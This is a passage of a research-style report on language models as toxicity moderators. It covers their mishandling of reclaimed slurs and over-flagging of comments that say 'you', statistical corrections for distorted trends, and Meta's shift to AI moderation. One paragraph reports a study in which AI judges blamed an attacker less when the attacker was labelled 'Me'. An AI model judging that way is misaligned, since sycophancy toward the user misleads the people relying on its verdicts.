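The closest experiment is in *The Pain Axis* (2026), which addresses a different question, how language models internally represent harm aimed at them. The researchers rewrote 60 hostile messages to a model so that the users insulted themselves, changing as little as possible ("You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot"). Averaged over 25 models, the self-insults scored 0.45 standard deviations lower than the originals on a measure of internal activity that the study associates with pain. In the 41 pairs that differed only in their target, the drop was 0.39 and appeared in 24 of the 25 models.

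These models therefore distinguish whom an insult is about, but they may not use this information when labeling toxicity. The original insults were aimed at the model, whereas a moderator mostly deals with insults between people. Researchers could adapt the method by asking the model to label both versions of each insult 0 or 1. For now, tests of reclaimed slurs are the nearest substitute, but they are imperfect because a model may react much more strongly to a slur than to "idiot".

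### The test of three slurs

The main test is *Policy Over Purpose*, in which Chance and Chang examined how eight language-model systems and Perspective handle reclaimed slurs. They used 300 posts from an earlier study by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, with 100 posts each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (the slur against gay men). About half of the posts come from Twitter and the rest from existing hate speech and toxicity datasets.

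The annotators were 21 members of the affected communities, recruited through groups such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. Six people labelled the n-word posts, six the f-word posts and nine the b-word posts. They had to assume that the post's author belonged to the targeted group and decide whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Chance and Chang combined pride and camaraderie into "reclaimed", counted "neither" as "derogatory", and used the majority answer as the gold label. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed by this measure.

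The systems give different kinds of output, which the researchers converted into the same two labels:

| System | Output | What counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat | A label and a reason | The label "derogatory" |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | A label and a reason, plus scores for hate and harassment | The label "derogatory" |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | The probability that a text breaks a written policy | A probability above 0.5 |
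| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a type of hazard | "Unsafe" |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Whether a request to an AI model is harmful | "Harmful" |
| Perspective | An identity-attack score | A score of at least 0.7 |

The systems that could answer in words received two prompts. The short one asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, without defining either term. The longer one defined both and told the model to assume the author belonged to the community. For ShieldGemma, the researchers instead added a line to its hate speech policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation.

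### Agreement near chance

The systems agreed poorly with the gold labels, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three slurs combined. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative and the highest, from Llama 3, was 0.04.

A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with the longer prompt. Systems built for moderation had no consistent advantage over general-purpose models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it is based on, but LlamaGuard 3 and Llama 3 were almost tied.

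WildGuard flagged every post in which the community considered the slur reclaimed. Its accuracy of 37% implies that it flagged derogatory posts slightly less often, about 90% of the time. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate. Labeling a proud or friendly use of a slur as hate misapplies the model's own policy, which defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people over personal characteristics.

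### What the definitions changed

The longer prompt raised F1 on the "reclaimed" class for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. When Llama 3 or WildChat changed a label, the new label was usually wrong.

The definitions also changed how the models explained their labels. With the short prompt, explanations of reclaimed uses of the b-word often contained words like "affectionately" and "playful". With the longer prompt, explanations for all three slurs relied on terms from the definitions, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". Even when models called a use of the n-word derogatory, the most characteristic word in their explanations was "reclamatory", which they had copied from the prompt. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions affect a model's justification more than its decision. But the short prompt asks for the label before the reason,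 so the explanations may not reflect how the models chose their labels.

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the policy change, but this may not reflect a big improvement in recognizing reclaimed language. Its violation probabilities fell for both kinds of use, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop of 0.13 changes the label only if the original probability was between 0.50 and 0.63. An operator could have cleared the same posts by raising the threshold to 0.63 instead of changing the policy.

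The researchers attribute the gain to lower sensitivity rather than better judgement. On the n-word, the probabilities fell almost equally, by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. On the b-word, they fell slightly more for derogatory posts. The overall drop was still twice as large for reclaimed posts, so ShieldGemma may have become somewhat better at telling the two apart on the f-word. Its new F1 is still below the 0.74 that a program would get by always answering "reclaimed".

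Lowering every score helps here because most of the posts use slurs in a reclaimed way. Such uses can be much rarer elsewhere. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) collected posts containing LGBTQ+ terms for a research competition, and only 9% of the English posts used them in a reclaimed way. On posts like these, lowering every score would prevent fewer reclaimed uses from being wrongly flagged and could let through more abuse, depending on how many of the other posts are hostile.

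### How reliable are the gold labels?

The weakest part of the test is the gold labels for the n-word. Chance and colleagues measured annotator agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On whether a slur was reclaimed, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.025 for the n-word. When annotators agree no better than chance, a different six people could easily produce a different majority. Even a model that classified uses of the n-word correctly might then have a kappa close to 0, so unreliable labels may explain part of the systems' worst results.

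Replacing the annotators with outsiders would not solve this. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Using community annotators avoids that difference, but they can still disagree with each other.

The gold labels also depend heavily on the question annotators are asked. Chance and colleagues separately told annotators to make no assumption about the author and asked whether the use was derogatory. They said yes 58.5% of the time, although 59% of the posts count as reclaimed when annotators assume the author belongs to the group. The short prompt leaves out this assumption, so a model could reasonably treat the author as an outsider and lose points. The longer prompt includes it, so its effect may come partly from the information about the author rather than from the definitions.

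Treating "neither" as "derogatory" adds more errors. Some f-word posts use the word in its British sense of "cigarette", and some b-word posts are about dogs. If annotators chose "neither" for these, a system that let them through would be marked wrong.

The guard models were also designed to detect something different from what the researchers scored. WildGuard detects harmful requests to an AI model, and these posts aren't requests. LlamaGuard 3 might label a post unsafe because of a threat elsewhere in it, even if the slur itself is friendly. Omni-Moderation's results are hard to interpret because the paper describes it as returning scores but also reports written labels and reasons from it, without explaining how it produced them.

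These objections don't excuse WildGuard, because a platform that removed the posts it flagged would have deleted every reclaimed post in the set, whatever question it was built to answer. But a fairer test would compare each system's flags with the annotators' answers about whether they wanted the post reported. Chance and colleagues did this for Perspective. For posts containing the n-word, its scores differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by 0.42 on average if the author was Black, and by 0.14 if not. Perspective was in effect scoring Black authors' posts as if outsiders had written them. By the same measure, it also gave a score 0.55 too high to a post whose author proudly applies the b-word to herself and says she loves it.

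The test is also weak evidence about current models. All eight systems date from 2024 or earlier, and at least five have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. A system combining the somewhat newer Claude Haiku 4.5 with a database of reclaimed terms won the English part of the MultiPRIDE competition. Its macro F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.58 for a small trained classifier. The lead was modest, but the English annotators agreed only weakly (alpha = 0.16), so the labels may again have limited how well any system could score.

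### A check for text about oneself

Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) tried to fix the problem earlier, in *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, using a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model first checked whether a post implied "That contains hate speech." If the post also implied "This text is about myself," the software overrode the first result and labeled the post harmless.

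On the *HateCheck* sentences, this check raised accuracy on reclaimed slurs from 33.3% to 65.4%, and on harmless swearing by 23 points, probably because people often swear about their own lives. But accuracy fell by 10 points on implicit insults, 5 on hateful questions and 3 on direct threats. A threat such as "I will hurt you" is partly about the speaker, which may be why the check marked some threats as non-toxic. Across the whole test set, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

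Goldzycher and Schneider acknowledge that the rule is crude, because people also use reclaimed slurs for others. The rule should suit ordinary self-insults better, since those are always about the speaker, but the researchers didn't test that. A hostile writer could also try to get around the check by adding a sentence about themselves.

The target of a slur seems to matter to people. Chance and colleagues fitted a model to predict whether annotators would report a post, and the model relied heavily on whether the slur was aimed at the post's author. Their measure shows how often the model used this feature, but not whether a slur aimed at the post's author made a report more or less likely.

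### Telling the model who wrote the post

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tried giving models the missing information about each post's author. They made templates from 109 posts by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and inserted eight LGBTQ+ slurs. Two of six transgender or non-binary annotators judged each resulting post twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the author did not. The annotators found 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed the author was a member of the group and 82.4% when they assumed otherwise.

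GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral then rated each post for harm using three prompts. The basic prompt only defined harm. The second added whether the author belonged to the group, and the third also included four worked examples with step-by-step reasoning before each score.

The identity statement alone helped little with posts by members. GPT-3.5's F1 rose from about 0.30 to 0.39, while the other two models barely changed. The table compares the basic prompt with the longest one on these posts. The shares of harmless posts flagged are estimates calculated from the published precision and recall.

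| Model | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% → 90% | 81% → 37% |
| LLaMA 2 | 90% → 78% | 70% → 21% |
| Mistral | 65% → 28% | 38% → 11% |

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 wrongly flagged far fewer posts and still caught most of the harmful ones. Mistral mostly flagged fewer posts of every kind. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the examples. With the longest prompt, GPT-3.5 caught 53% of the harmful posts by outsiders, compared with 80% when the prompt only identified the author.

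Dorn and colleagues also tested the models on 464 posts whose wording makes clear that the writer belongs to the group, for example by calling it "us". No model had an F1 above 0.24 on these posts, and the researchers conclude that models fail to use such clues. However, the published recall figures are all multiples of 1/15, which implies that only 15 of the posts were harmful. With so few, even a moderate false positive rate produces a very low F1. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts in this set, compared with 81% of all harmless posts by group members, and the other two models also flagged a smaller share. The models therefore seem to have used the clues a little, though they still flagged far too many harmless posts.

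The models' harm scores depended heavily on which slur was used. With the basic prompt, the choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' scores. The slur's influence on the models shrank as the prompt gave them more context.

### The risks of relying on identity

Reliable information about whether a poster belongs to the group a slur targets would be very useful. On the posts Dorn and colleagues used, a rule that allowed every slur from a member and removed every slur from an outsider would be right more than 80% of the time for both members and outsiders. It would probably do worse on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose posts that were likely to be harmless from a member and dropped those that sharply divided the annotators. The rule would also allow slurs that members use to hurt each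 other.

A platform usually doesn't know whether an author is gay or Black, so it would have to guess or ask. MultiPRIDE tested whether profiles help by giving competitors the authors' biographies for the Italian and Spanish posts. Ferrando and colleagues list 24 systems that ran both with and without the biographies, and 15 did worse with them. The largest gain in macro F1 was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. Many biographies contained only phrases like "Music lover", which gave no useful information about the slur.

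Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 predict from each post and user biography whether the user was affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community. They used the predictions only to train a small classifier, which did no better than one trained without them. The predictions may have been a poor guide to reclaimed use, because DeepSeek classed about 40% of the users as affiliated, while fewer than 20% of the posts contained reclaimed slurs. Tedeschini and Fasulo warn that profiling users in this way raises problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping.

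A platform that routinely made such guesses would be building a list of people who are probably gay or transgender. If the list leaked, or a hostile government demanded it, the people on it could be in danger, including anyone the model had misclassified. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities, even to improve moderation, because it supports surveillance. One of their interviewees described losing a Facebook Marketplace account because the word "trans" was in their profile.

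Asking users to declare their identity would avoid having to guess it, but some users can't safely answer, and abusers can lie. It would also be hard to decide who counts as a member of a group. Another interviewee, who is transgender, doesn't use the f-slur because they see it as reclaimed mainly by gay men who aren't transgender.

Knowing who is speaking can also bias a model's judgement of speech that contains no slur. In Kim and colleagues' joke experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku's malice score (from −1 to 1) was 0.47 higher, and GPT-4o's 0.20 higher, when a white person told the joke to a Black person than the other way round. A quarter of the jokes were self-deprecating. A platform that supplied identities to help the model judge slurs would therefore risk unfair verdicts on other posts, unless it supplied them only for posts that contained slurs.

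Chance and Chang would rather send posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers and involve the affected communities in writing the policy. Human review costs more, and the annotators' disagreements suggest that the verdict would often depend on which reviewer saw the post. A less intrusive option might be to describe the forum instead of the author. The prompt for a queer support group could explain that members use certain slurs for themselves and their friends, and that using one to hurt someone is still forbidden. This needs no information about individual users, though an outsider who joined to harass people could exploit it. *Policy Over Purpose* tested only general definitions, so it doesn't show whether a community's own rules would work better.

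## Comments flagged for saying "you"

Language models also flag many harmless comments that, unlike those containing slurs or self-insults, have no word more suspicious than "you". Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but non-toxic when "they" replaced "you".

The example comes from Yue and Vance, who tested seven models on the news comments described earlier. The comments date from 2015 to 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues published labels for them in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) to test whether classifiers treat identity groups unfairly. To study who replies to whom, Yue and Vance rebuilt 270,967 reply threads containing 1.25 million comments. Haiku and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B labelled every comment, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and four other open models labelled a sample of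 about 60,000.

The models answered with a single letter standing for one of the raters' four labels, and Haiku's reasoning phase was off. Yue and Vance turned the answers into flags in two ways. The first, the model's own cut, flags every comment the model labels toxic or very toxic. The second flags as many comments as the crowd did, about 7.6%, starting with those the model rates most toxic.

### How often "you" leads to a flag

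The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that the crowd considered non-toxic. Second-person words include "your", "yourself" and contractions such as "you're".

| Labeller | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own cut | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, own cut | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify, at the crowd's flag rate | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

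Detoxify is a small classifier that Yue and Vance used as a stand-in for Perspective. Its false positive rate roughly triples, but the increase is only six percentage points, compared with 39 for Haiku.

Haiku's flagging rate also rose among comments of similar length, which matters because long comments have more room for both "you" and an insult. It rose from 8.3% to 42.9% even among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive.

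Comments that say "you" a lot may still differ in other ways, such as being more likely to ask a question or disagree with someone. Yue and Vance therefore replaced "you" with "they" or "them" in all 24,116 second-person comments in the smaller sample and had Haiku label both versions. On non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words, this lowered Haiku's flag rate by 12 points, about a third of the 39-point difference in the table. Much of the difference must therefore come from other features these comments share.

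The replacement rule sometimes produced bad grammar, such as "I bet them're wrong". But when Sonnet paraphrased clearly non-toxic replies from deeper in threads, Haiku flagged 26.7% of the versions that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person. Changing "they" to "you" in similar replies raised the flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

Some of these flags are easier to defend than the one on the article recommendation. Haiku also flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which no rater had called toxic, and cleared it when "you" was changed to "they". Many moderators would flag the original too. The pronoun also matters because insulting someone in the conversation is more likely to drive them out of it than insulting someone who isn't there. No human rated the rewritten comments, so it is unclear how much human ratings would have changed too.

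Removing "you" before labelling would be an imperfect fix. Across the sample, it lowered Haiku's false positive rate from 18.8% to 15.8%, but also lowered the share of toxic comments Haiku caught from 65.0% to 60.7%. On the invented forum with 80 toxic and 920 harmless posts, that would mean about 28 fewer wrongful flags and three more missed toxic posts.

A pronoun can affect a model's answers to some questions more than others. Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, gave four models Wikipedia disputes that ended in a personal attack and renamed one speaker "Me". When the attacker was "Me", the models blamed the attacker 8.2 percentage points less often, even though the text they were given included the attack. Their answers about whether an attack had occurred changed by less than one percentage point.

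### How false positives create a trend

Researchers often ask whether online arguments become more toxic as they go on. One way to measure this is to fit a straight line to the share of toxic comments at each reply depth, where 0 is the comment that starts a thread, 1 is a reply to it, and so on. The line falls by 0.12 percentage points per level with the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 with Haiku's.

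Haiku's trend rises with reply depth because deeper comments address someone more often. Among non-toxic comments, a second-person word appears in 23% of those that start a thread and 61% of those six or more replies down. When Yue and Vance compared comments with the same number of second-person words, the difference between Haiku's trend and the crowd's almost disappeared.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments at each of five reply depths, and 100 of the comments at each depth are toxic. At every depth, a model flags 60% of the toxic comments, 10% of the harmless comments without "you", and 20% of the harmless comments with it.

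| Reply depth | Harmless comments with "you" | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60 | 108 | 16.8% |
| 1 | 30% | 60 | 117 | 17.7% |
| 2 | 40% | 60 | 126 | 18.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 60 | 135 | 19.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 60 | 144 | 20.4% |

In the model's labels, toxicity rises by 0.9 points per level of depth, although the true share of toxic comments is 10% at every level. The whole rise comes from false positives.

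Yue and Vance prove that a model's trend always splits into three parts:

model's trend = (TPR − FPR) × human trend + F + T

TPR and FPR are the model's overall true and false positive rates. F is the trend created by changes in the false positive rate with depth, and T is the same for true positives. If a model makes mistakes equally often at every depth, F and T are zero on average. The trend then shrinks but keeps its direction, as long as the model flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones. For Haiku, the three parts are −0.06, +0.94 and +0.04, so nearly all of its reported rise comes from false positives.

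Rewriting "you" removed two thirds of the difference between Haiku's trend and the crowd's, because it lowered flag rates more on deep replies than on comments that start a thread. Among clearly non-toxic comments, the rate fell by 8.9 points for deep replies and 2.9 points for comments that start a thread. "You" usually means the person being answered in a deep reply, but it may mean readers in general at the top of a thread.

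A researcher who relied on Haiku's labels would usually reach the wrong conclusion. In all 200 samples of about 100,000 comments each, Haiku's labels and the crowd's gave different results on whether toxicity rises, falls or does neither. In nearly half the samples, the crowd's labels showed a significant fall and Haiku's a significant rise. Haiku also exaggerated the link between toxicity and thread length. With each doubling in length, toxicity rose 1.93 percentage points according to Haiku's labels and 0.15 according to the crowd's.

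### Why matching the flag rate isn't enough

At its own threshold, Haiku flags 22% of comments, nearly three times as many as the crowd. Its four possible answers are too coarse for a higher threshold to correct this, so Yue and Vance asked Haiku and Sonnet to rate each comment from 0 to 100 and flagged the highest-rated 7.5%, the crowd's share in the smaller sample.

This reduced the distortion (the model's trend minus the crowd's) but didn't remove it. The distortion fell from 1.19 to 0.39 points per level for Haiku and from 1.40 to 0.49 for Sonnet. A threshold controls how many comments a model flags but doesn't change how they rank, and comments that say "you" rank too high. Even at the crowd's flag rate, each of the seven models had a false positive rate 3.3 to 5.1 times as high on comments with at least four second-person words as on comments with none.

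Haiku's improvement came mostly from the new question, which changed both the definition of toxicity and the scale. When Yue and Vance used the same ratings to flag 20% of comments, close to Haiku's original rate, the distortion was still only 0.51. Sonnet's improvement came mostly from flagging fewer comments.

Over-flagging "you" doesn't always make toxicity appear to rise with depth. At the crowd's flag rate, four of the five open models had distortions between 0.18 and 0.26, while Gemma's was indistinguishable from zero because its other errors fell with depth and cancelled the effect. A high flag rate doesn't always produce a rising trend either, since toxicity still falls slightly with depth if we flag the 22.3% of comments that the largest shares of the crowd voted toxic.

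### Why good agreement can hide the problem

Before using a model, researchers usually check a few hundred of its labels against human ones and report an overall measure of agreement such as kappa. In the invented forum, this check would not reveal the false trend. The model's kappa is 0.33. If the model flagged 126 harmless comments at every depth, it would make the same number of each kind of mistake and have the same kappa, but there would be no trend. If its false positives fell from 144 to 108 with depth, kappa would still be 0.33, but toxicity would appear to fall.

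Even near-perfect agreement with the crowd can produce a false trend. Yue and Vance calculate that a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many news comments as the crowd could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. The extremes are worst cases, in which every mistake falls where it distorts the trend most. Among the models and classifiers they tested, those with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed the direction of a trend, but no language model came close to that kappa on the news comments. Of the seven language models, Sonnet and Haiku agreed best with the crowd when set to flag as many comments as the crowd did, yet they also distorted the depth trend most.

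The standard correction for known error rates makes Haiku's result worse. It divides the model's trend by TPR − FPR to undo the shrinking that evenly spread mistakes cause. In the invented forum, 0.9 / (0.60 − 0.14) gives a rise of about 2 points per level, although the true trend is zero. On the news comments, the correction likewise increases Haiku's rise from 0.93 to 2.02.

### Does context help?

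The crowd raters saw each comment without the one it replied to. When Yue and Vance gave Haiku the earlier comment too, the share of replies it flagged rose from 22.4% to 30.9%, even though that context might have shown that "you" was an ordinary part of answering someone. Haiku's distortion among replies also grew, from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, while Sonnet's barely changed.

Context tends to make people more lenient. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, had new raters judge 10,000 of the news comments with the earlier comment shown. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for 9.6%. "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile alone, but not as an answer to someone trying to remember a film title. (An earlier test in *Toxicity Detection* (2020) pointed the other way, with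 context making nine Wikipedia comments toxic and four non-toxic, but it covered only 250 comments.)

Haiku seems to react to the exchange as a whole when it is given both comments. If both address someone, its false positive rate rises from 36% for first replies to 50% at depth 5 or more. Among replies where at least one of the two comments contained "you", rewriting the pronouns in both removed only a quarter of the distortion. Perhaps Haiku treats two people answering each other directly as a quarrel, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

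Other changes to the prompt also failed to reduce the distortion. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not by itself toxic made it flag slightly fewer comments overall, but raised its distortion from 1.24 to 1.50. Eight labelled examples improved its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but raised the distortion to 1.53. Letting Haiku reason before answering, instead of giving only a label, raised the distortion most, to 2.07.

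The original crowd may have missed real hostility because it lacked context. The best evidence against this comes from the new raters, who, like Haiku, saw the earlier comments. Among the replies they judged, toxicity fell by 0.13 points per level of thread depth according to their labels, but rose by 1.92 according to Haiku's. The new raters called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original crowd, though some of that drop may be due to the change of raters. The site's own moderators did reject slightly more of the supposedly non-toxic comments deeper in threads, but that increase was only a quarter as steep as the rise in Haiku's false positives.

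### Other forums and chatbot conversations

Haiku also over-flagged comments containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages. Yue and Vance asked it about whatever each dataset's human labels measured, such as hate speech or personal attacks. Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than other harmless comments, compared with 16.9 points on the news comments. The over-flagging didn't turn a falling trend into a rising one. On Gab, for example, hate speech fell by 1.95 points per level according to the human labels and by 1.01 according to Haiku's.

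In conversations between people and chatbots, a message containing "you" was no more likely to get a false flag, although messages with three or more second-person words still were. Most harmless messages in these conversations address the other party, so Haiku may treat "you" as normal there. If so, the bias depends on the apparent type of conversation. The study uses only English datasets, and its only commercial models are Claude models, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in other languages or other companies' models.

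### Correcting the trend with human labels

Researchers can still use a biased model if people label a sample of the same comments and the researchers use those labels to estimate how far off the model is at each depth. Replacing the model's labels in that sample alone would barely help, because the rest would still be biased.

Suppose people label a random quarter of the invented forum's comments at each depth, and the samples are typical. At depth 0, the model flags 42 of the 250 sampled comments, while people call 25 toxic. The model has flagged 17 too many, and each sampled comment represents four, so the estimate for that depth falls by 68, from 168 to 100. At depth 4, the model flags 51 and people again call 25 toxic, so the estimate falls by 4 × 26, or 104, from 204 to 100. The estimates for the two depths now match, so the false rise is gone.

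Statisticians have several versions of this method. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two of the main ones, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning (DSL), and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages for both. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that DSL works no matter how biased the model is, as long as researchers know each item's chance of being sampled for human labeling and this chance is never close to zero.

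Yue and Vance's version, Threadsafe, chooses the sample more carefully. It starts with a small pilot sample and uses the human labels to train a simple model that predicts the rest, based on the language model's answer, the scores of cheap classifiers and the comment's place in the thread. It then picks more comments for people to label in four rounds, updating the predictions each time. The final estimate is

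Σ b × p + Σ b × (z − p) / π

The first sum covers all the comments outside the pilot, and the second covers those that people labelled in the four rounds. The pilot comments are counted using their human labels. b is how much a comment affects the trend, p is its predicted probability of being toxic, z is its human label (0 or 1), and π is its chance of selection. Dividing by π gives more weight to comments that were unlikely to be chosen, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are bad.

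Threadsafe mostly picks comments that strongly affect the trend and are hard to predict. Their chance of being picked is roughly proportional to |b| × √(p(1 − p)). For two comments at the same depth, one with a predicted probability of 50% is about 3.6 times as likely to be picked as one with 2%. Threadsafe picks part of each round at random, so a confident but wrong prediction can't exclude a comment.

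Yue and Vance tested Threadsafe by hiding the human labels in their datasets and revealing only those it requested. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the correct answer about 95% of the time, even with only 250 labels. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, its intervals for trends were typically a quarter narrower than DSL's. On the news comments, the typical margin of error for the depth trend was:

| Human labels | Margin of error (points per level) |
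|---|---|
| 250 | ±1.34 |
| 1,000 | ±0.54 |
| 8,000 | ±0.16 |

A thousand labels are therefore typically enough to rule out a rise as large as Haiku's 0.93, but even 8,000 are too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend. Each label combines the verdicts of several raters, usually four, so a thousand labels require at least about 4,000 judgements. Using one rater per label would make the intervals about 1.5 times as wide.

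The correction also has the same limitations as the raters. If they see comments without context, it estimates how people would rate them without context. It fixes only the overall trend and leaves the model's verdict on each comment unchanged, so a platform could report accurately how toxic its discussions are and still remove the comment recommending an article.

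## Meta's shift from human reviewers to language models

In 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave language models much of its human reviewers' work. The public evidence on how well that has gone comes mostly from company statements, employees and people who lost posts or accounts. Yue and Vance could measure how far off each model's verdicts were because the news comments came with human labels, but outsiders can't do the same for either platform.

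### From a limited trial to half of all reviews

In January 2025, Meta reduced its automated scanning for rule violations because, as its policy chief Joel Kaplan wrote, the scanning had caused too many mistakes. Meta then gave language models a narrower job. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, they took posts out of the queue for human review when Meta was sure that the posts broke no rule. A mistake at that stage can leave abuse up but can't take down a harmless post. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes a statement from Meta the same year that language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas".

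On March 19, 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules (Meta, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools are built on large language models, and Accenture was among the vendors that supplied human moderators.

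By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, the *Financial Times* reported. Meta aimed to automate 90% or more for some types of violation by the end of the year, according to Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places the halfway mark in 2025, before the March announcement. Insiders suggested that Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its AI investments, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta denies this and says its aim is better moderation.

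Meta also laid off 10% of its workforce in May and later scrapped a second round of layoffs, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Meta had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60% but abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology didn't work as well as expected. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how many moderators left. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the layoffs included people who judged accounts and handled appeals.

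### What Meta has disclosed about its method

Meta's public description includes no prompt or output format. Its models might return a single digit, a category or a written analysis. It is also unclear whether they see the conversation around a post.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. A model takes over only after it has consistently done better than the existing system, and Meta then keeps monitoring its accuracy. People still write the policies and train the models.

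The *Financial Times* reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It also reported that the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so Meta's method probably involves more than a zero-shot prompt. Appeals are a good source of difficult cases, but they leave out wrongful removals that no one contested. If models take over the appeals too, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train them on.

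Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to code words, emoji meanings and slang. But it gives no accuracy figure for any language.

### Employees and Meta disagree

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes employees' accounts of the change, which the *Guardian* published on November 25. The employees said the AI systems have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts they shouldn't. Users have a harder time getting these mistakes fixed, even if they know someone at Meta. Some teams have only half or two thirds of their former staff, and one employee who tried to raise an issue with certain teams found that they no longer existed.

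In June, insiders had made similar complaints to the *Financial Times*. They said the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta was moving too fast and had too few measures of performance.

In response to the *Guardian*, Meta said that in tests the new systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations.

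Both accounts could be accurate, because employees are likely to hear about the cases that went wrong, while an average can be based mostly on easy ones. The employees are anonymous, work for a company that has been cutting jobs, and give no error counts. Meta gives numbers, but it ran the tests itself and has an interest in the result.

Meta has also quoted the same two numbers since at least June. A spokesman repeated them in July, and in November the company attributed them to its "latest tests". Meanwhile, it was replacing Gemini with Muse Spark. New tests may have given the same results, but if Meta was repeating old results, the figures may describe a model it no longer uses.

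### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

A percentage change is hard to interpret without a starting point. The closest public figure to one is "enforcement precision", which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June. If this means the share of enforcement actions that were correct, about one in eleven of Facebook's was wrong. Both figures are global averages and don't separate decisions made by language models from those made by older software and people.

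Suppose that human reviewers remove 1,000 posts with a precision of 91%, so 910 removals are right and 90 are wrong. Suppose also that they miss 310 posts that break the rules, a number invented here because Meta gives none. Models that find 10% more violations would correctly remove 1,001 posts. How many harmless posts they remove depends on what Meta counts as a mistake:

| Reviewer and meaning of "mistakes" | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Violations missed |
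|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 910 | 90 | 310 |
| Models, if it means the number of wrongful removals | 1,001 | 78 | 219 |
| Models, if it means the share of removals that are wrong | 1,001 | 85 | 219 |
| Models, if it means wrongful removals plus misses | 1,001 | 129 | 219 |

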